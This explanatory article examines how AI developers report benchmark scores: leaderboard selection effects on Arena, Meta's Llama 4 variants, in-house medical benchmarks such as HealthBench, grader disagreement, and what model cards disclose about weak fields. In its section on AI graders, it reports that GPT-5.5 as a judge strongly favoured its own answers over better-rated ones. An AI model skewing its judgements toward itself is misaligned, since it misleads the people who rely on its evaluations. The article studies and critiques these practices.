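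The same arithmetic matters more for professional tests, which are often small. Suppose 27 versions of a model would each answer 70% of tax questions correctly in the long run, and the developer tests each version on a fresh random set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is then about 4.6 percentage points, so the best version should score about 79%. A developer that published this score without mentioning the other 26 would overstate its model's accuracy by about nine points, perhaps without realising it.

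### The operator's reply

Arena disputed much of this account. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, that large companies submitted more versions because they developed more, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise.

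That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A developer who picks the higher of two scores that differ only by chance is exploiting that noise. With a standard error of 11 points, the scores of two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. In a note titled *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. Arena also distinguished finding a version that really is better, which is one purpose of a benchmark, from finding one that was merely lucky. Its simulation put the effect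 of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

Arena added that this excess shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model. If a version enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and receives 3,000 more, and the score counts all votes equally, the excess falls by half. But the launch announcement still shows the score from the first day, and journalists may keep quoting it after the leaderboard has changed.

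Picking a version that really is better on Arena can also mean passing over one that is better in a particular field. Singh and colleagues observe that a developer usually finishes with several candidates that are good at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide between them. The version that visitors like best may, for example, be less accurate on tax questions than another candidate.

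### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model it released in April 2025, to Arena's leaderboard, where it came second. When Arena later tested the standard version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Luck cannot explain this difference. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for style. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

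Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions, and blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. But Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known the details. If his account is right, no customer could have obtained a single model that achieved all the advertised scores.

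Maverick also had a weakness with long texts that its leaderboard rank did not show. Meta advertised that it could take in a million tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. But in a test by the website Fiction.live of how well models understood long stories, Maverick answered only 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%. That result would have mattered to a law firm choosing a model to analyse a long contract.

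Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats the score of any model that a developer tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the scored version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

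These rules deal with lucky scores and substituted models, but developers can still keep bad private results to themselves. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena's most recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. But developers cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

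### Checking the scores that developers do publish

The problems so far come mostly from developers choosing which results to publish, and false scores seem to be rare. Chan concluded that specific claims about benchmarks are almost always correct, even when the headline claims around them are misleading. Epoch AI, a research group, checked published scores by running GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and comparing the results.

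| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% (from a third party) | 51.3% | −2.7 |

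None of the differences was statistically significant, but Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so it would probably have missed a three-point exaggeration in any one model. Taking the seven self-reported scores together gives a more sensitive test. They were 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. That is compatible with little or no exaggeration, but not with an average exaggeration of five points.

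Llama 4 Maverick passed this check too, which suggests that a developer can report one benchmark accurately and still give a misleading impression with another. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to check, because many researchers have the questions and a program can mark the answers, so a developer that exaggerated its score would run a high risk of being caught. Epoch's result is therefore weaker evidence about the accuracy of scores on the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, some of which outsiders may never have tried to repeat.

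### What a missing score can tell an outsider

A developer may have good reasons to leave a benchmark out. For example, a benchmark is saturated when all the leading models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. That may be why MMLU ranked 35th among closed models but first among fully open-source ones, which are often less capable. Dropping MMLU also removes some of the few legal questions in common use, even if nobody intended that.

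Some tests contain serious errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's appearances in 2025 announcements came after this review, so known errors don't seem to have deterred many developers from using it.

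A poor result can also come from the way a test is marked. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis at first rejected answers from Llama 4 that began "The best answer is". After it started accepting them, the overall score of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, The Decoder reported. A developer with only the first score would have had a fair reason not to publish it. Developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost, especially where experts must mark the answers.

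Since tests go missing so often, a single gap is usually weak evidence. Suppose that one model in five is weak in some field. In the worst case, every developer with a weak model leaves out the test for that field. The share of weak models among those without a score is then

share of weak models overall / share of releases without the score

AIME 2025, the most common benchmark, was missing from 53.2% of releases. If one model in five were weak at competition mathematics, at most 0.20/0.532, or 38%, of the models without an AIME score would be weak. If one in five were weak at law, the maximum for a legal test that appeared in only 5% of releases would be 0.20/0.95, or 21%. A law firm could learn almost nothing from the missing score, because nearly every release omits that test. In economic models of disclosure, buyers can infer bad news from silence only because they have reason to expect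 a result.

A missing score is stronger evidence of weakness when the developer published the same test for its previous model. Suppose that developers publish the score again 95% of the time if the new model does well, but only half the time if it does badly. If one new model in five does badly, then 10% of all models are weak and have their score omitted, while 4% are strong and have it omitted. A model with a missing score therefore has a 71% chance (10/14) of being weak. Before drawing that conclusion, a buyer should check whether the old score was already close to the maximum and whether the new result has moved to the model card.

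A gap is also more informative if close competitors all report the test, or if the developer advertises its model for that field. Without such comparisons, a gap is hard to interpret, as the missing figure in Epoch's table shows. Mistral had not published a GPQA Diamond score for Mistral Large, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. The model had the lowest score of the eight in the table. But it was also the oldest, dating from July 2024, so a low score was likely whether or not that was why Mistral hadn't published one.

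## Benchmarks that developers build for medicine and other professions

Because popular benchmarks contain little professional work, some developers build their own. OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, in May 2025, and later that year GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. In April 2026 it added HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. The Chinese company Alibaba has also built a medical benchmark. These tests provide detailed evidence about fields that are often missing from launch announcements, but each developer also sells a model that it evaluates on its own test. It can affect the result through its choice of tasks, scoring rules, graders, human comparisons and publication date, without falsifying any scores.

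### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and the model being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, whose rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, as Zheng, Li and colleagues report in *ClinConsensus* (2026), the paper that introduces Alibaba's benchmark. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good reply should contain, and negative points if it describes a fault. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is then

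points from all the criteria the reply meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old swallowed some iron tablets an hour ago but seems fine, and asks whether to wait. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call a poison centre or emergency services now | +10 |
| Warns that a poisoned child can look well at first | +6 |
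| Asks how many tablets the child took and how strong they were | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests making the child vomit | −8 |

One reply tells the parent, in plain language, to call a poison centre now and to make the child vomit in the meantime. It earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of a possible 24, or 21%. Without the advice about vomiting, it would earn 13 points, or 54%.

A second reply, also in plain language, warns that the child may only look well and asks about the tablets, but it omits the most urgent advice, which is to call someone. It still earns 14 points, or 58%, more than even the corrected first reply. If the question about the tablets were worth three points instead of five, the corrected first reply would score higher, by 59% to 55%. A small change in one weight can therefore determine which of two models scores higher.

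Alibaba's benchmark avoids this problem by scoring every case on 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how much more serious some clinical errors are than others.

Physicians write HealthBench's criteria, which limits how far OpenAI can weight individual criteria to favour its own models. But OpenAI can train its models to give the kinds of answers that physicians reward. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that it turns their feedback into rubrics for measuring later responses. Developers can also train models directly on rubrics. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites research in which training on weighted criteria improved HealthBench scores substantially more than training on simple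 ratings did.

This kind of training is legitimate, and it may make a model more useful to patients. But if a company's benchmark and training reflect the same idea of a good answer, its models will have an advantage on the benchmark over equally competent models from companies with a different idea, and no test for leaked questions would detect it.

### A benchmark released with a product

OpenAI published HealthBench Professional together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores from the launch:

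| Source of the answers | Score | Lead over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 12 points higher than the best competing model, but only 1.1 points of that lead came from the underlying GPT-5.4 model. The other 10.9 came from putting GPT-5.4 in the clinical workspace, which includes a search tool for medical literature. The competing models had no equivalent workspace, and the comparison included no other specialised clinical product. A hospital could conclude that the workspace probably helps GPT-5.4, but not that ChatGPT for Clinicians is better than the other clinical tools it might buy.

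OpenAI released the benchmark and the product together, so competitors and outside researchers could not examine the test before OpenAI published its headline result. OpenAI did publish the data, so others could check the scores later. It also pointed out that its models rank at the top of two outside evaluations, MedHELM and MedMarks.

OpenAI was less open about its role in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI funded the benchmark, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI launched its o3 model. It also reports that they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

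OpenAI published a second, much more favorable figure when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians had tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, or all but about 28. This is consistent with the score of 59.0, because a response can be safe and accurate but omit half of what a rubric requires, and everyday questions are easier than the ones OpenAI chose for its benchmark.

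### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI selected the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional from a pool of 15,079. About a third came from red teaming, in which physicians look for a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

That kind of selection can change both scores and rankings. Suppose that 20% of the cases in a pool are hard for a developer's model, which scores 40 on them and 80 on the rest, for an average of 72. If the developer builds a benchmark from the pool in which 70% of the cases are hard, the model's score falls to 52. A competing model that scores 50 on the hard cases and 75 on the rest would be slightly behind on the whole pool, at 70, but ahead on the benchmark, at 57.5.

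Choosing cases that OpenAI's own models did poorly on probably lowered its scores, and may have helped competitors whose models have different weaknesses. A company that only wanted a high score would have chosen cases its models handled well. But the advantage to competitors may not last, because OpenAI knows better than anyone which cases its models failed and can work on those weaknesses before the next release.

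Alibaba used other companies' models to find hard cases for its benchmark. Experts graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed cases on which the combined score was above 50%. This rule could favour Alibaba's own Qwen models, because it would keep cases on which only Qwen did well and remove cases on which only Qwen did badly. It could have this effect even if Alibaba picked the three models simply because they were good.

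OpenAI left itself less freedom to choose the professions in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total earnings if at least 60% of the work was digital. Because official statistics determined most of the list, OpenAI could not easily leave out a profession in which its models did badly. The professionals who wrote and graded the tasks included former employees of Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, so the benchmark also provides evidence about finance and law.

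Even so, the choice of tasks may favour AI models in general over human professionals. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. It also gives models all the context they need, whereas a lawyer may spend days finding out what a client's problem is. When OpenAI's researchers supplied less context, the models did worse.

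Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, ahead of the company's own GPT-5. Experts rated 47.6% of Claude's work as good as or better than a professional's. They particularly liked the formatting of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A scoring rule that gave more weight to accuracy might have put GPT-5 first, but OpenAI used the experts' overall preferences. OpenAI also ran Claude through Anthropic's interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files.

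The result shows that a developer can build a test fair enough for a competitor's model to win. Human experts chose the winners, rather than an OpenAI model. They may sometimes have guessed which company's model they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

### Comparing models with physicians

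The physicians who scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI had selected cases that were hard for AI models, which probably also helped the physicians. Neither the conditions nor the choice of cases suggests that OpenAI made the human baseline artificially weak.

The physicians' score of 43.7% measures how much of a weighted list their written replies covered, after an adjustment for length, not how often their advice was correct. A cardiologist who answers a colleague's question in two accurate sentences may leave out most of the list because the colleague already knows it.

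Alibaba's benchmark shows how large this effect can be. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models in the study met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on the full benchmark, but an AI model graded their answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

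Most of the physicians in Alibaba's pool were residents, who are still in specialist training, and more senior doctors might have scored higher. But qualified doctors are unlikely to miss two-thirds of what matters in their patients' care. Their low scores more likely reflect rubrics that give points for long, complete written answers, which AI models produce easily and busy doctors seldom write. A claim that a model "outperforms doctors" on such a test is therefore better evidence about written answers than about medical practice.

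### When an AI model marks the answers

OpenAI checked HealthBench's automated grader by comparing GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians'. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. MedHELM reported a similar result, with a correlation of 0.47 between its panel of AI graders and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

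These figures show that an automated grader can be as good as one more physician, but also that physicians disagree a great deal. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the benchmark's physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each pairing of reply and criterion, and in 22.5% of pairings they did not all agree.

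Borgohain and Mariathas first tested whether some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore have made little difference, and clearer criteria would have helped only somewhat.

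Disagreement was most common on whether a model should have asked for more context (30%), and it was almost 26% on emergency referrals. Missing or ambiguous information in a question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Medical uncertainty that would remain even if the question were complete had no measurable effect. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce disagreement a little by describing patients more fully, though missing information explained only about 3% of the total variation.

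Agreement between physicians also doesn't prove that they are right. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a critique by Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion may increase disagreement, and that evaluators should instead use clinical guidelines with version dates. Linking each criterion to a guideline would also let outsiders check whether the criterion was correct and up to date.

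A biased grader can also shift scores on borderline cases without anyone noticing. Suppose physicians are evenly split on 20% of the criteria. A neutral grader would mark half of these as met for every model. A grader that is biased toward one model's style might mark three-quarters as met for that model, which would raise its score by five percentage points. The grader's agreement with physicians would not change, because either decision agrees with half of them. Five points is more than four times the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional.

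AI judges sometimes favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians. The researchers then had the three general models judge the same pairs without telling them which systems had written the answers.

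They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation with the physicians' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude, but −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. When the three judges were combined, the average was still only −0.07. However, all the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

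These judges chose the answer they preferred and had no rubric. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decides only whether a reply meets a criterion that physicians wrote, which leaves less room for preference. The experiment therefore shows that self-preference is a risk, but not how large it is on HealthBench. A simple precaution is to grade with another company's model. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, chose GPT-5.1 as its main grader, and OpenAI has no reason to favor Qwen.

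### A test with a hospital's own questions

A peer reviewer's objection led to the best test of these worries. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 from HealthBench. GPT-5 scored highest.

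In the paper's *Peer Review File* from *Nature Medicine*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the best-performing models. The reviewer argued that this would favour models trained with similar ideas about style and safety, even if no questions had leaked. Another reviewer thought OpenAI had very likely used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop its later models, though neither reviewer had direct evidence of this.

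Vishwanath and colleagues made two main changes. They replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which decided by majority vote. They also collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had asked a private version of GPT during their work. The questions were unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training.

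Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The revised study used newer models and added Google's AI Overviews, the free summaries that appear above search results. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the HealthBench scores, and the review file gives the physicians' ratings:

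| System | HealthBench, graded by AI panel | Hospital questions, rated by physicians (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The general models still scored higher than the specialised tools when the evaluation did not use OpenAI's questions, rubrics or grader. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher, so one or two unusual raters cannot explain the result. The physicians often gave different scores to the same answer, but much of that disagreement averages out over the 300 ratings each system received.

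The result is much less reassuring about HealthBench for comparing OpenAI's models with their closest competitors. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench but scored slightly lower than Gemini on the hospital's questions, where the three general models did not differ significantly. This could be because HealthBench favours OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.2 really is better at the kinds of conversation in HealthBench, or because 100 questions are too few to reveal a modest lead. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

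The reviewer who first objected accepted the new panel as an improvement but noted that models from the same companies were still both being tested and being used as graders. Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

The physicians' ratings have limits too. Their ratings for harmful content and invented facts did not differ significantly between the systems. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness in communication, not knowledge. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), Spichak reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested that general models benefit from being fluent and conversational.

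The researchers also had to use the specialised tools through a web browser, because neither offered the API access they used for the general models. Hidden settings in those websites may have affected the answers.

### A second study with the opposite result

The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence. For accuracy, its share of wins minus its share of losses was +24.7 percentage points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. It also came first for clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

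Commercial interest could have affected this study too. The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, and they had agreed on the data collection plan with the company. They also wrote their statistical plan in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and about half of those had accounts with the company.

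In both studies, the type of product that had supplied the questions did best. General models did best on questions that NYU Langone's clinicians had typed into a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence did best on questions that Feng and colleagues took from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may ask different tools different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

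The source of the questions cannot fully explain why the two studies got different results. Feng and colleagues also included 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still came first, although its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence was more than 25 points behind GPT on HealthBench questions.

The two studies used different versions of the systems, different samples of questions and very different ways of marking the answers. At NYU, AI models checked each answer against a rubric. In the other study, physicians read two answers on a topic in their own specialty and chose the better one. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

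Because these studies disagree, a hospital has reason to distrust any general claim that one type of product is better. It could learn more by collecting 100 questions from its own clinicians and having its own specialists judge the answers blind. That test would still not show whether patients do better. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

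### What outsiders found by running the benchmarks again

OpenAI published the data for both HealthBench benchmarks, so other researchers could run them without its help. *InclusionMed* (2026), by a collaboration that includes staff of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, reviewed 388 medical benchmarks and found that only 104 provided enough material to be reproduced directly. The collaboration tested eight models on the original HealthBench and then dropped it because the scores no longer separated the models well enough. It kept HealthBench Professional as one of five tests in a combined index.

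Of the ten top-ranked models on that index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the two highest scores on HealthBench Professional in all six named medical specialties. On the index as a whole, they ranked fourth and fifth, behind Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's models may do best on HealthBench Professional because the company trains them to give the kind of answer the benchmark rewards. But three of the five other tests require a model to carry out work, such as updating a patient's record or processing an insurance request, instead of answering a question. OpenAI's models may also be better at advising clinicians than at doing these jobs.

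The new results also show that a developer's benchmark can help find the fields where models are weak, including the developer's own models. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology but only 56.5 in paediatrics. Across the ten models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. All ten did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. A children's hospital could learn much more from these figures than from the single score of 59.0 in OpenAI's launch.

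HealthBench Professional tests conversations with clinicians, so it provides little evidence about how well models do the administrative work that takes up much of a hospital's time. On a separate test of such work in the United States, GPT-6 Astra successfully completed 16.0% of the cases, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each completed 25.3%. None of the five tests in the index was designed mainly for patients and the public, who also use these models for medical advice.

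## What model cards say about weak fields

A buyer who learns little from a launch announcement can turn to the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because companies were releasing models with very little information about where they failed. Faults often came to light only after release. The researcher Joy Buolamwini, for example, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish a one- or two-page record with every model, reporting results separately for different groups of people and for conditions, such as poor lighting, that might affect performance.

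"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates by age and sex. The model was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled anyone else as smiling. The paper also calls for results on combinations of groups, citing a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory jobs. The court rejected the claim that it discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. Similarly, a model could do well in tax law and in Thai but badly in Thai tax law.

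"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that a card list the uses that the developer considers out of scope, much as toys carry warning labels. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The card can also recommend another model that would suit the user better.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asks developers to list the factors that might foreseeably affect performance, list the factors they actually report, and explain any difference. The developer of a general-purpose model might write that performance probably varies between law, medicine and tax, and that nobody has tested the model on tax. Buyers could then tell an untested field from a withheld result, which the investors in Dye's model could not do.

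Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who make it. They did not expect cards to prevent misleading claims, and they also recommended outside audits.

### What recent cards contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched a flagship model in September 2026. The table below compares what their cards provide for three professions, and adds MedGemma, Google's family of open models for medicine. The Claude Fable 5.1 entries come from the capability results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra entries come from the safety, health and hallucination chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Gemini 4 Argon entries come from the limitations section of its card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The MedGemma entries come from Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* and *MedGemma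 1.5 model card*. Anthropic has since published a card for its 5.2 models, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Scores: 62.1% on HealthBench Professional, 60% on HealthBench | Scores: 90.8% of criteria met; all criteria met in 19.1% of tasks | Score: 80.2% on questions about US Treasury documents, with a warning about PDFs; other tests mix finance with other fields |
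| GPT-6 Astra | Scores: 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 58.3 on HealthBench | Test of factual errors, not split by field | Test of factual errors, not split by field |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General caution | General caution | General caution |
| MedGemma | Clinical benchmarks; longer conversations not tested; possible sensitivity to wording | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The HealthBench scores in the table include a deduction for long answers. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra before the deduction, 74.2% to 68.2%, but 2.6 points lower after it. The benchmark takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so Claude's 12.1-point deduction implies that its answers averaged about 6,100 characters, almost twice the 3,185 that OpenAI reports for Astra. The two companies' scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic used one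 of its own models as the grader. A busy clinician may also care more about the length of the answers than about a 2.6-point difference.

Neither company's health scores show which patients or questions its model handles badly. The benchmark can provide some of that information. *InclusionMed* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on it by specialty, and OpenAI could put a similar breakdown in its card.

Anthropic's results on the Legal Agent Benchmark are more revealing. Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote the benchmark's tasks in the style of a partner's request to an associate. On average, Claude met 90.81% of the criteria for a task, but it met all of them in only 19.09% of tasks. A law firm can conclude that about four in five pieces of work had at least one fault.

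The two figures also show that Claude's misses were concentrated in some tasks. Every task had at least 23 criteria. If Claude had missed 9% of criteria at random, it would have completed at most 11% of tasks perfectly (0.908²³), and only 0.5% of tasks with the median of 56 criteria. It completed 19% perfectly. The tasks with more misses could be in particular areas of law, or could simply be harder. The benchmark covers 24 practice areas, but Anthropic reports only the overall figures.

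OpenAI tests for factual errors using conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not separate the results by field, so an accountant can't tell from them whether Astra's answers about tax improved.

For Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists the general limitations of frontier models, such as hallucinations (invented facts), and occasional slowdowns. It also warns that the model's knowledge may be less up to date "in some domains", but doesn't name them. A tax adviser would need to know which domains they are for the warning to be useful.

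Google does not describe limitations in the cards for some of its models. For the limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* then refers them to the card for the older Gemini 3 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Cross-references avoid repetition when nothing has changed, but a newer model may have different weaknesses from the one before it, and a model that controls a robot can fail in ways that a chatbot can't.

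Short or empty descriptions are common among smaller developers too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 model cards and found performance results in only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections. Of the filled-in limitations sections, 11.6% included a disclaimer, such as a statement that nobody should treat the model as a clinical diagnostic tool.

### Limitations that a user can act on

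Suppose a card stated that a model misses 4% of dangerous drug interactions when a patient takes more than ten medicines. A pharmacy that sees 50 such interactions a month could expect the model to miss two, and could ask a pharmacist to check prescriptions by hand for patients taking that many medicines. If the card said only that the model "may make mistakes", the pharmacy would not know whose prescriptions to check.

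One way to test a stated limitation is to ask whether it would be equally true of every other model. "May make mistakes" would be, so it can't help anyone choose between models or decide which tasks need checking, although it does let the developer say later that it warned its customers. A useful statement of a limitation names a task or condition in which the user should do something differently. An error rate makes the statement more useful but isn't always necessary.

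Google's MedGemma 1.5 card passes this test without giving a rate. Google says it has not evaluated the model for conversations with several exchanges, and that the model may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than Gemma 3, the general model Google built it on. A hospital could therefore avoid using it as a chatbot, or test that use first, and could try several wordings of the same request. In the MedGemma 1 card, Google says that people who work only with text may be better off with the text-only version, which does slightly better on some text tests. This is the kind of recommendation Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Google also says that developers must validate MedGemma for each specific use, which is sensible advice but leaves the deployer to find the remaining weaknesses.

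Anthropic also warns that models do substantially worse on the Treasury documents when they have to read the original PDFs instead of extracted text. When Databricks, the company that made the test, gave Claude Fable 5 the documents as images, the model scored 57.9% on the harder questions. The closely related Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% with extracted text. A bank can act on this warning by extracting the text before it gives documents to the model.

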